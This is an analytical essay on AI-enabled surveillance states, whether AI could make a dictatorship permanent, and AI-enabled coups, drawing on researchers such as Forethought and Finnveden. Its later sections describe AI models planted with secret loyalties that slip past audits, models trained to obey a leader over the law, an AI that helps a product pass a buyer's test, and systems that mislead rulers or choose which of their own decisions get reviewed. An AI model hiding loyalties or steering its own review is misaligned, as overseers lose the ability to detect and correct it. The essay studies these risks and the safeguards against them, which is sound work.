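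A one-standard-deviation increase in the density of Stasi informers, a little over a third of the average, lowered people's trust in strangers after reunification by 0.1 standard deviations. It also cut their income by €84 a month and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The method assumes that districts did not differ in other ways that mattered, which is plausible because officials drew the borders hastily and districts had no power to make laws. But it compares heavier with lighter spying, so it can't measure the full harm of living under the Stasi.

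This kind of damage has mixed effects for a ruler. People who distrust strangers find it harder to organise a protest, but a weak economy gives them more to protest about.

Software may avoid some of these drawbacks because it does not need to turn someone's friends into spies. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu used an experiment, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion to argue that digital and in-person surveillance both deter people from taking part in politics. Xu expected digital surveillance to spread quickly without much resistance because it is less intrusive.

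People may object more to surveillance once they know what it is for. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China and told some participants how the state uses surveillance for political control. They argue that people weigh the risks against the benefits, and so may accept one measure and reject another when the risks are clear to them. People in China have reason to be careful when answering questions about state surveillance.

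The effect on behaviour may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that this fades as they get used to being monitored and revise their view of the risks of disobeying. If they relax because most violations have no consequences, an AI system that detected and punished every violation could stop the effect from fading.

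### The ruler's information problem

Xu accepts that arresting people for their views may teach others to hide theirs, which would leave the government worse informed in the long run. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) uses this problem to argue that AI can weaken dictatorships. Elections, a free press and open argument help a democratic government find out when a policy has failed. Dictatorships get less of this feedback, and machine learning does not make up for it, because the model is trained on what people dare to say and what censors allow to remain. Suppose farmers praise a failing policy because they are afraid. The model's output shows that the policy is popular, the leader extends it, and more farmers have a reason to praise it. The error is hard to correct because the people at the top may never see it.

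Officials also distort the data. *Juking the Stats*, a study of authoritarian information problems in China, explains that leaders judge local officials by economic statistics because auditing all of them would cost too much. This gives the officials a reason to manipulate the figures instead of improving the economy.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a mathematical model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but gives the ruler more to lose in the future. The ruler therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and so makes more mistakes. The model shows how rational rulers could end up badly informed through their own choices, but it does not measure how often this happens.

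People hide their views more in some countries than in others. In most of the authoritarian countries that the World Values Survey covers, people do not skip questions about their government unusually often. People in China consistently do, and most of the evidence that surveillance reduces protest comes from China.

A government can use foreign data to make up for some of the damage that censorship does to its own. Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data flow both ways between democracies and dictatorships, and that data from democracies help authoritarian governments build AI for repression. A model trained on uncensored foreign text can recognise sarcasm or a coded complaint even if nobody at home dares to publish one. But foreign text contains very little about what people in a particular Chinese county think of their local party secretary.

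The research on protest and the warnings about delusion partly concern different kinds of knowledge. Police need to know who is organising a protest to stop it, while a leader trying to avoid a famine or a disastrous war needs to know what is going wrong across the country and be willing to hear it. A government can therefore be good at finding organisers and still make terrible decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* gives the Great Leap Forward, which led to China's great famine, as an example of a ruler's miscalculation, and Mao's government survived it. A ruler's ignorance endangers the population, but people trying to regain political control cannot count on it to bring the ruler down.

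### Whether more capable AI would solve it

More capable AI would probably help a ruler most against dishonest officials. A system with access to data on electricity use, freight and bank payments could check a county's growth figures without relying on county officials. Officials might respond by running empty factories at night, but that costs more than falsifying a report.

Hidden opinions are harder to detect. A model could infer them from behavior, such as whose funeral someone attends or when they stop reading the party newspaper, rather than from what people say. But most of the confirmed opponents in its training data would be people the police already suspected, so it might miss a new kind of opposition.

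Even perfect knowledge of people's opinions would not be enough to predict an uprising, because whether people join depends on how many others have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the example of a crowd of 100 people. One person will start a riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two people are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who was waiting for one rioter waits for two instead, nobody follows the first rioter. A surveillance system that made such a small error about one person could be wrong about what 99 people would do.

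The police do not need to make that prediction if they can detain the person who would start the riot, because nobody riots in either version without that person. Xu's theory depends on the same idea, which explains how surveillance could protect a government that understands its people poorly. Better AI would make it easier to find instigators in time, even if it could not predict how the rest of the country would behave without them.

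Rulers who use AI still influence what they are told. If a leader punishes people for bad news, the engineers who run the system have a reason to make its reports more favorable. A leader who wants the truth would depend on the system for it, and a misaligned AI could mislead them more thoroughly than any adviser could, especially if it also managed the records they would use to check its reports.

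### How far the evidence extends to superintelligence

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, argue that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, makes them cheaper and obscures who is accountable for them, but does not originate them. They compared six systems, including Flock's number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and Xinjiang's police platform. They found features that enable abuse in both democracies and dictatorships, in different combinations, though they had expected these features to vary greatly between the two. Because they chose well-documented systems, which are often the controversial ones, the comparison cannot show how often such technology leads to authoritarian rule.

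If AI mainly extends old practices, the older studies are a reasonable guide to its first effects, which would be more arrests of organisers and fewer concessions to everyone else. But they are a poor guide to how large those effects could become. The data on protest and arrests end by 2020, before states could use language models to read a whole population's messages. The formula from *AI-tocracy* also gives implausible results when extended far enough. It predicts that the weather has no effect on unrest once the police have about four standard deviations more facial-recognition AI than average, and that beyond that point good weather for protesting would reduce protest. The effect of a superintelligence can't be estimated from the effect of a few more software contracts.

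Comparisons between Chinese localities also miss effects on the country as a whole. If surveillance drives protesters from one prefecture into the next, the estimates exaggerate how much it helps the national government. If arrests in one city frighten activists everywhere, the estimates are too low.

There is even less evidence about elected governments. None of the studies of protest or government survival examines whether leaders still lost elections and left office after a democracy acquired powerful surveillance AI. In every country studied, the government still needed police, soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. Governments have often fallen when those people refused, and nobody has yet observed a government that could do without them.

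## Judging whether a surveillance state could become permanent

Dictatorships can end when police and soldiers refuse to cooperate. A government that no longer needed their cooperation could not fall that way, but to become permanent it would also have to prevent the other ways dictatorships end, or make them so unlikely that their combined probability was very small.

### How dictatorships have ended

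A leader's death has often softened totalitarian rule. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives, as the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on the blog Econlib (2005). A participant in an Econlib book club suggested that this happens because dictators get rid of anyone ruthless enough to challenge them, which leaves milder people to take over. North Korea may have avoided this by keeping power in one family, though another participant doubted that family succession reliably selects for brutality.

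AI could weaken the limit that death places on a ruler's power, either by speeding up research into ageing or by pursuing the ruler's goals after the ruler dies. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives an extreme example: if Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

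Many rulers have fallen to their own supporters. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) distinguishes these cases, in which the army or security forces launch a coup or allow one, from revolts that succeed against a loyal army. Plotters have to recruit colleagues, which is more dangerous when AI reads every senior official's messages. But whoever runs that AI knows their secrets and becomes the ruler's most dangerous rival. Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, was in roughly this position in 1953. His colleagues arrested him within four months of Stalin's death and later had him shot.

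Even before AI, popular revolt was probably a weaker threat to dictators than it seems. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown. Caplan (2007) replied in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* that this seriously overestimates how much the threat of revolution restrains them. If surveillance also lets the police arrest organisers early, the threat shrinks further.

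Economic failure mostly brings governments down by triggering the other causes, for example when unpaid soldiers stop obeying or a neighbour can afford a better army. If AI and robots did most of the work, strikes would do a government little harm. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with such AI might be so rich that its rulers could spend heavily on stability without making anyone poorer.

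War ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, considers whether AI could make one country stronger than the rest of the world combined. That country could then force its rivals to submit by threatening them, but only if they couldn't catch up in time. If several countries reach the same capability within months of one another, they all still face the threat of war, and AI makes that war more dangerous.

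The last cause is comparison with freer countries. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in those countries were so obviously richer and happier. AI could filter foreign news and translate it misleadingly, but it can't easily hide the gap from the officials who have to compete with those countries.

### Caplan's argument about succession and rivals

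In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) combined two of these causes in an argument about whether totalitarian rule could become permanent. He noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and asked whether that was inherent in such rule or an accident. If it was an accident, later dictators could learn from how those regimes ended.

His answer was that totalitarian states, to last, need successors who believe in the system. But as long as freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn weakens their belief. His main evidence is Stalin's and Mao's successors. It follows that the most dangerous technology is anything that solves the succession problem, and the most dangerous political change is a move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from. A Cato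 Institute essay against world government adds that people harmed by such a government's policies could not leave for another country.

Caplan was writing before modern AI, and one technology he considered was genetic testing. On Econlib he quoted his own suggestion that a regime could defend itself by testing people's genes instead of searching their minds for doubts, since political views are partly heritable. AI offers a more direct method. An official who has published nothing disloyal may still have written decades of messages that a model could assess.

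Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. When he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), he called it a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

North Korea fits the theory poorly. It has survived since 1948 beside a far richer and freer country that speaks the same language, and power has passed twice from father to son. Its rulers accepted the poverty that came with isolation, and nuclear weapons and Chinese support offset much of the resulting weakness. The dilemma is therefore real, but a regime can survive it for a long time.

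China shows a different limit of Caplan's estimate. By his standard, totalitarianism there largely ended under Deng, yet the Communist Party has never left power. According to the abstract of *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to remake human behaviour. A government that wanted only to stay in office could therefore leave people's beliefs alone and still be impossible to remove. Caplan's 5 per cent would not include that kind of entrenchment.

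### The arithmetic of durability

Suppose a regime has the same chance h of ending in every year. Its chance of surviving t years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself t times, and the time by which it has a 50 per cent chance of having fallen, its half-life, is:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | practically none |
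| 3.7% | 18.4 years | practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 years | 90% |

Frantz and colleagues found that recent dictatorships fell at an average rate of 3.7 per cent a year, which means about half would fall within 18 years. Their most favourable estimate of how much digital repression helps a government survive, which is doubtful, would raise that half-life only to about 28 years. Nothing in the statistical record comes close to permanence, so the argument that a surveillance state could become permanent has to rest on what future AI might do.

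The risks from separate causes of collapse roughly add up, so removing one matters far more when the others are already gone. If a regime has a 1 per cent yearly risk from the leader's ageing and 4 per cent from coups, revolts and wars, it lasts 20 years on average. Abolishing ageing through medicine would raise that only to 25. But if the regime had already eliminated coups, revolts and wars, it would last about a century on average, and abolishing ageing would make it permanent. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay only four years longer without ageing. That is reassuring about today's dictators, who face many other dangers, but it is a poor guide to how long one who had eliminated those dangers would last.

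The same sum works in the public's favour. If one possible cause of the regime's end still carries a 1 per cent risk each year, the regime's half-life is at most 69 years, even if it has completely suppressed every other cause.

A regime that faces the same risk of ending every year will eventually end, even if the risk is small. At 0.1 per cent a year, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. But the risk may fall over time. If it is 5 per cent a year for the first 20 years, 2.5 per cent for the next 20, and keeps halving every 20 years, the regime has about a 13 per cent chance of never ending, because the later risks shrink so fast that their total stays small.

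Finnveden and colleagues describe how a ruling group could first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries. The group might not set out to last that long. If AI made wars and upheavals come much faster, leaders might need unusually stable institutions just to survive their own natural lifetimes, and once those institutions existed, making them last longer could take little extra effort.

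Another worry is any state of affairs that a society can enter but never leave. If a country has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling into tyranny and the same chance of escaping, it will be free about half the time over the very long run. If it can never escape, it has a 63 per cent chance of being trapped within 1,000 years, and that chance keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

This argument is weaker because a constitution that reliably prevented tyranny could also be permanent. If the yearly chance of permanent tyranny were 0.1 per cent and that of a permanently secure free order 0.4 per cent, tyranny would come first one time in five. Finnveden and colleagues accept the point and suggest that a good institution might resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes. They think some stability of this kind may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking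 hold permanently.

### The three steps of "AGI and Lock-in"

"AGI and Lock-in" makes the fullest argument that permanence is technically possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The argument does not depend on superintelligence. It covers what people could build and leaves open whether they would build it.

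The argument that a surveillance state could become permanent begins with preserving a set of goals exactly. Written constitutions do this badly, because their authors die and nobody can ask them about new problems. With AGI, the founders could spend months explaining their aims to a model and then store it, so that later officials could consult the original about any case. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

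Computers can keep such a record intact by storing copies and comparing them. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong digit about 3 times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. Storing the copies on different continents keeps a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid.

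The AI must then carry out those goals faithfully. This depends on solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that an entrenched government would face an easier version because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. The government could also use slow, expensive methods to check its AI, because it could ban less carefully checked AI that might outcompete it.

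An AI that starts out aligned might still change its values as it learns, because values and knowledge seem to be mixed together, at least in people. To limit this drift, the government could regularly reset its systems to a tested earlier version and have systems with less exposure to new information supervise those with more. It could also put hard questions to several fresh copies of the original AI, each briefed differently, and adopt the majority view. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress so that it never faced a question its founders had not already answered. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of their argument because they cannot show that they have thought of every source of drift.

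The last requirement for permanence is preventing disruption from outside. A government with unchallenged military and economic dominance could spread everything it needed across the world, so that only a global disaster could destroy it. By one estimate, natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending civilisation or humanity. If that risk stayed constant, civilisation would have a half-life of nearly 700,000 years, and AI that did not need crops or sunlight should survive even longer.

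Surveillance would deal with human opponents, most thoroughly by assigning an AI as capable as a person to watch each citizen constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. Finnveden and colleagues cite past declines in the price of computation ranging from 6-fold to 300-fold a decade. At those rates, the yearly cost after ten years would be between $292 and $14,600 a person, still far more than having a cheap model read people's messages.

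They doubt that a government would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to settle parts of space it did not control. It might let citizens say what they like, because they could not threaten it. Free speech would then be poor evidence that people still control their government.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. AGI must exist, its developers must have learned to align it, and most of the world's military and economic power must back one institution that wants to keep its position. No outside power can be strong enough to intervene, except alien civilisations, which Finnveden and colleagues expect nobody to meet for a very long time. Without alignment, ordinary politics is still unlikely. They think misaligned AI would more probably end up ruling, and the dictator would then lose control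 along with the public.

### Other ways to fix the future in place

MacAskill adds that political arrangements could become permanent without a single world government. One country could entrench its own regime and keep a stable share of global power if defence were much easier than attack. Two rival countries could build a treaty into their military and police AI, provided each could inspect the other's systems. Such a treaty might prevent wars, but it would bind later generations who never agreed to it.

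People might also make their own opinions permanent. If technology let them edit their beliefs, a party loyalist could choose to support the party forever, perhaps under pressure from others who had already done so. Later generations could also have their preferences chosen for them, because whoever creates AI systems chooses those systems' preferences, and parents might one day do the same for their children.

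MacAskill thinks that a lasting dictatorship might not need surveillance, since nobody has to watch citizens who were made to agree. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* considers genetic engineering for docility and compares such a state to animal bodies, which have kept their cells from rebelling for hundreds of millions of years. But bodies get cancer, and each one dies. They have lasted that long by reproducing, which is closer to a long line of governments than to one that never ends.

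In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring major changes far faster than institutions were designed to handle, leaving no time for slow trial and error. They expect more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI matches human researchers. Authoritarian countries might also expand their industry faster than democracies by saving more and ignoring environmental rules, which could give them the military lead that the lock-in argument requires.

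### Objections and how well the replies hold up

Many people find permanence implausible because history has always been in flux. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always comes to rest. He points out that leaders die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes, and that technology could remove all of these limits. His reply shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but not that society is like a roulette wheel, which stops because of measurable friction.

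Drifting goals are harder to deal with than corrupted storage. Majority votes work when errors are independent, as random damage to stored copies mostly is. But copies of one AI that read the same misleading argument may all reach the same wrong conclusion. When Desai and colleagues tested a model repeatedly on the same comments, it mostly repeated its mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues propose briefing the copies differently, which would help with errors that depend on the briefing but not with a flaw that every copy inherited from its training.

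An entrenched government could avoid much of this by learning as little as possible, but only if it has no rivals. Japan almost completely gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that froze its AI to protect its goals would be in a similar position if any foreign country kept improving its own AI. This is Caplan's dilemma with AI in place of party officials: the regime must either let its AI learn enough to compete, which may change the AI's aims, or fall behind. "AGI and Lock-in" avoids this problem by assuming that one institution already dominates the world. That assumption is false as long as several independent powers have advanced AI, so foreign competition is the most important of the objections in practice.

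Rivalry among leaders could prevent a surveillance state from becoming permanent. The people who control the strongest AI will seldom agree on what it should protect, and whoever loses that argument may lose permanently, so each has more reason to fight than in an ordinary struggle for office. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI might make compromise easier. A general and a president who distrust each other could have an AI enforce their bargain, and neither could later break it. But both would have to be sure that the AI did not secretly favour the other, and they would have to agree before either felt strong enough to act alone.

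An AI has no career to protect, so it might tell a ruler about errors that a frightened official would hide. But safeguards meant to stop the AI's goals from drifting could suppress these warnings. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching an AI's reasoning for signs of doubt about the institution's founding principles. Suppose the founders required every region to grow its own grain, and a changing climate makes this disastrous. An AI that works this out and recommends abandoning the rule will look much like one whose goals have drifted. If the institution resets it, the next version will start without the warning.

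The founders could give the AI a broad purpose, such as keeping everyone fed, instead of a fixed rule about grain. That would reduce the problem, but a broader purpose leaves more to interpretation, which makes drift harder to recognise. A bad harvest would not necessarily bring down such a regime, since many rulers have survived famines. A mistake about its own security would be a more serious danger. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty here, because a single hack might do worldwide damage once power is sufficiently centralised.

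### Estimates of the chance

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent, and stresses how uncertain this is. It assumes that a dictator who tried to entrench their rule would have a 5 per cent chance of success if the technology made it possible. Raising that to 50 per cent, with the other factors unchanged, would raise the overall estimate tenfold, to as much as 10 per cent. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate is not a reason to stop resisting.

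Caplan's 5 per cent is closer to the other estimate than it looks, because it covers totalitarianism that could begin at any time in a thousand years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. An older edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rejected his figure on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan required it to last only a thousand years, and a regime with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of ending has a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

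Finnveden and colleagues estimate only whether permanence is possible. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years if it accepted complete stagnation. They also think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years, leaving alien civilisations aside. There is no past case to check these estimates against, and a reader who doubts that alignment is solvable should lower both considerably.

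The estimates also leave out a less extreme outcome: a surveillance state in one country that allows a private life, tolerates some criticism and stays in power for two hundred years. This must be more likely than the global version, because it requires neither world domination nor an AI whose goals never change. For the people living under it, it would be little different from a permanent one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some protections, such as agreements to share power, have to be in place before AI becomes that capable. A government or company has far more reason to sign such an agreement while it might still lose the race for advanced AI than after it has won.

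## Finding out whom the system obeys

A surveillance state still needs people to carry out its orders, and people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line obeyed, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

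Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army went in without him, and a military court sent him to prison. One person's refusal matters when nobody else will take over, or when the public hears about it in time to act. AI could remove both conditions, because copies of one obedient model could fill every post, and there would be no resignations to alert the public.

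*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the Oxford research group Forethought, describes three ways in which a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. They could make AI openly loyal to one leader, give it secret loyalties, or keep the strongest systems for themselves. The paper is mainly concerned with AI that outperforms top experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

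### Three ways around human staff

An AI system can be made loyal to a leader openly, without deception. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tensions with a rival. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Heads of state often have a legitimate claim to command the army, which makes it hard to object when they ask for machines that obey them.

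A surveillance agency could end up serving one leader without anyone giving an illegal order. Governments rarely use many of their powers in full because they lack the staff. If AI did the work, a leader could tell it to check every opponent's tax returns, building permits and driving record for violations, and to leave supporters alone. A human tax inspector given that instruction might well leak it.

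A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its official instructions. The beneficiary might be an executive at the AI company, a government official or a foreign state. Such a loyalty could be very hard to notice in a surveillance system, because the system would only have to leave things out. If it never flagged the organisers of one faction, officials would see a list of suspects that looked normal.

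*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) suggests that public scrutiny and market pressure may be enough to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical detection. That distinction is less clear for surveillance agencies. Their instructions to an AI are usually classified, so a loyalty that everyone inside an agency knows about may still be secret from voters.

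*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, separates narrow loyalties from broad ones. A model with a narrow loyalty does one fixed thing in response to a particular signal, while one with a broad loyalty looks for chances to help its hidden master in everything it does and works out for itself how to help. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) considered simple triggered behaviour already feasible. They thought the models of the time lacked the intelligence and independence to scheme for someone more broadly, but might soon have both.

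A model can also favour someone without anyone intending it. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. An agency that relied on such a model for political analysis would have risked getting answers slanted towards Musk's views, whether or not xAI intended it.

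Forethought worries most about company executives who have replaced their engineers with obedient AI. An executive could order that AI to make the next model secretly loyal. Each model could then pass the loyalty on to its successor until one was running military systems. By the time a ministry tests the product it is buying, the loyalty may have been handed down through several models, and the AI that built the product may have put great effort into making it pass the test.

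Exclusive access to the strongest systems would help a group seize power even if the government used little AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up research, a few months could become an enormous lead. Whoever controlled the best system could use it to build weapons in secret or plan a takeover. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so the group would not have to defeat the whole army.

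In surveillance, exclusive access to more capable AI also misleads the agency's supervisors, because they judge what the agency can do by the AI they know. A parliamentary committee may think a database is harmless because nobody could make sense of it, when the agency has a model that can. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties easier to plant, since auditors with weaker AI may not have the tools to find them.

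The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the notes to an interview with Forethought's Tom Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 10 per cent over the next 30 years, or about 0.35 per cent a year if the risk is constant. There are no past cases to check this estimate against. More than 200 ordinary coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had them. Forethought attributes this to soldiers there being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far armies and police forces replace their personnel, and with what.

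### The safeguards and their difficulties

Forethought proposes training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, though the law may be least clear in a constitutional crisis, when obeying it matters most. Most of the other safeguards it proposes limit what any one person can do with the AI.

An army could give each officer only a small group of machines, so that a general would still need the officers' cooperation. Or it could let the machines act together but require several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for a bigger change of plan. Perhaps a court could also veto unlawful orders. A surveillance agency could similarly require officials from two separate bodies to approve any search for a journalist or a member of parliament. But approvals take time, which an army at war may not have, and they add little protection if the same leader appoints everyone who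 gives them.

Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement, to protect against a system that ignores its orders. But whoever holds the switch could disable the country's defences, so control of the switch needs to be shared too.

If a government buys from several suppliers, a hidden loyalty in one company's products can't give anyone control of the whole army. This works only if the suppliers are independent. If they all used one developer's AI to design their products, that developer could have compromised all of the products. A single national AI project would remove the safeguard altogether, so Forethought opposes creating one unless other dangers make it necessary. It accepts that such a project might be better at keeping foreign spies out and might reduce the pressure to race.

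Auditors can look for hidden loyalties directly. Forethought proposes letting them examine the model's inner workings, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code, though companies may refuse. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a politician in several small models and found that questioning the models mostly failed to reveal it, while checking the training data did. This is a good reason to insist on seeing the data, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that harmful training data can look innocent, so checking it may not reveal every loyalty.

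Security at an AI company has to guard against the company's own executives. Different teams can handle different stages of training, and several people can review each piece of code. Staff can also calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the finished model's file and store it in several places. If anyone alters the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the stored copies. But this check can't detect a loyalty that was already in the model when staff took the fingerprint, or a change to anything outside the file, such as the written instructions an agency gives the model. These measures also slow research down, so managers have a reason to drop them.

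Reviewers can check logs of how people use the AI, but many steps towards a coup look like ordinary work. For example, lobbying is legal, and people often look for security flaws in order to fix them. A pattern may show up only across many conversations, so reviewers need to see all of them.

Forethought recommends preventing exclusive access by sharing powerful systems with company staff, auditors and legislators from all major parties. Because some abilities are dangerous in anyone's hands, it would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and restrict weapons design while having several government bodies oversee it. Surveillance AI fits this scheme badly, because if the opposition could also run the state's surveillance system, two parties rather than one could spy on everyone. The opposition instead needs to be able to test the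 system and read its logs.

Because any of these checks can miss something, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend "AI control", treating a model as possibly compromised and blocking harmful actions as they happen. This works better for a robot that raises its gun than for a surveillance system that leaves a name off a list. The monitoring software may also be compromised, so governments should get it from a different source than the system it monitors.

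A determined leader could dismantle much of this. Forethought replies that a government cannot change its supplier's terms alone, that other powerful people would resist losing their say, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy chance came up. The last point is plausible, but Forethought does not measure it. A supplier's terms protect the public only while the government can neither coerce the supplier nor do without it.

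### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A country could also lose political control without a coup or any conspirators. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that governments take notice of ordinary people partly because of elections and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. They argue that this dependence may matter even more than voting, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

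States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lives on oil money has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and can pay the army and the elite to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could put other governments in a similar position, drawing revenue from AI companies' profits and using AI for much of their administration and policing. Davidson similarly told 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need healthy and empowered citizens to compete with others.

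This outcome can come about without anyone wanting it. Governments adopt AI because their rivals are adopting it and because it can work all day at lower cost. If they can control it, it also won't take bribes or build up a following, as officials sometimes do. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state pays an income to everyone who has lost their job to AI, those people depend on a state that no longer needs them.

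Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They concede that limits on AI have drawbacks that give companies and countries a reason to evade them, and they see such limits mostly as stopgaps.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) makes a similar argument about economic classes. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped their factories. If robots run the factories and AI suppresses dissent, elites no longer have that reason to make concessions. They would not need workers even in the way feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be catastrophic.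 He imagines a family that converts its car factory to make household robots, which then farm the family's land and do the housework. Because the family no longer buys or sells these goods and services, the state has little to tax.

Carvalho expects a small human elite to end up in charge, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that politicians and owners may also lose their influence as decisions pass to AI systems. They also imply different warning signs. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a state that grows rich on taxes from AI, so an assessor should watch how much of the budget comes from a few AI companies. Carvalho describes a state that struggles to tax the wealthy at all. In both cases, the government stops relying on ordinary taxpayers.

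Carvalho's remedies include stricter competition policy and choosing some legislators by lot. But he says elites could stop needing workers even in a competitive AI market, so breaking up AI companies would not solve that problem. Legislators chosen by lot would be harder for an elite to capture in advance, but they would help only if the legislature still had power over the state's AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how people would react. In their account, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people shape how a technology develops, and that the expectation of advanced AI alone could set off major conflict before it arrives. The criticism is fair and also applies to Carvalho's end state, though Carvalho insists that the outcome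 is avoidable. But whether resistance works depends on its timing, because strikes lose their force once employers no longer need the workers.

Governments may also have reasons to look after people other than needing them. Most pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, yet many democracies treat them generously. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy. These cases suggest that established institutions can survive for decades when governments depend less on their people. They do not show that institutions could survive without any such dependence, because pensioners have working relatives, Norway still needs its workers, and no country has yet had a population in which almost nobody works or serves in the army.

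### Rulers who lose control to the AI

A ruler who no longer answers to the public may not be in command either. If a minister doubts an AI's report on a threat, there may be no human who has read the messages behind it, and the only alternatives to its recommendation may be other options that an AI has prepared. Officials are already getting used to AI assistance. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 64 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

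The number of decisions makes review harder. Suppose a system decides a million times a day whether to flag someone, and 200 reviewers spend ten minutes on each case they check. In an eight-hour day they get through 9,600 cases, just under 1 per cent. If they pick cases at random, they will notice a common fault, because one bad decision in a thousand would give them about ten examples a day. But if the system mishandled only ten cases, say those of ten judges, the reviewers would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing even one. If the system itself chose the cases for review, it could leave out those ten.

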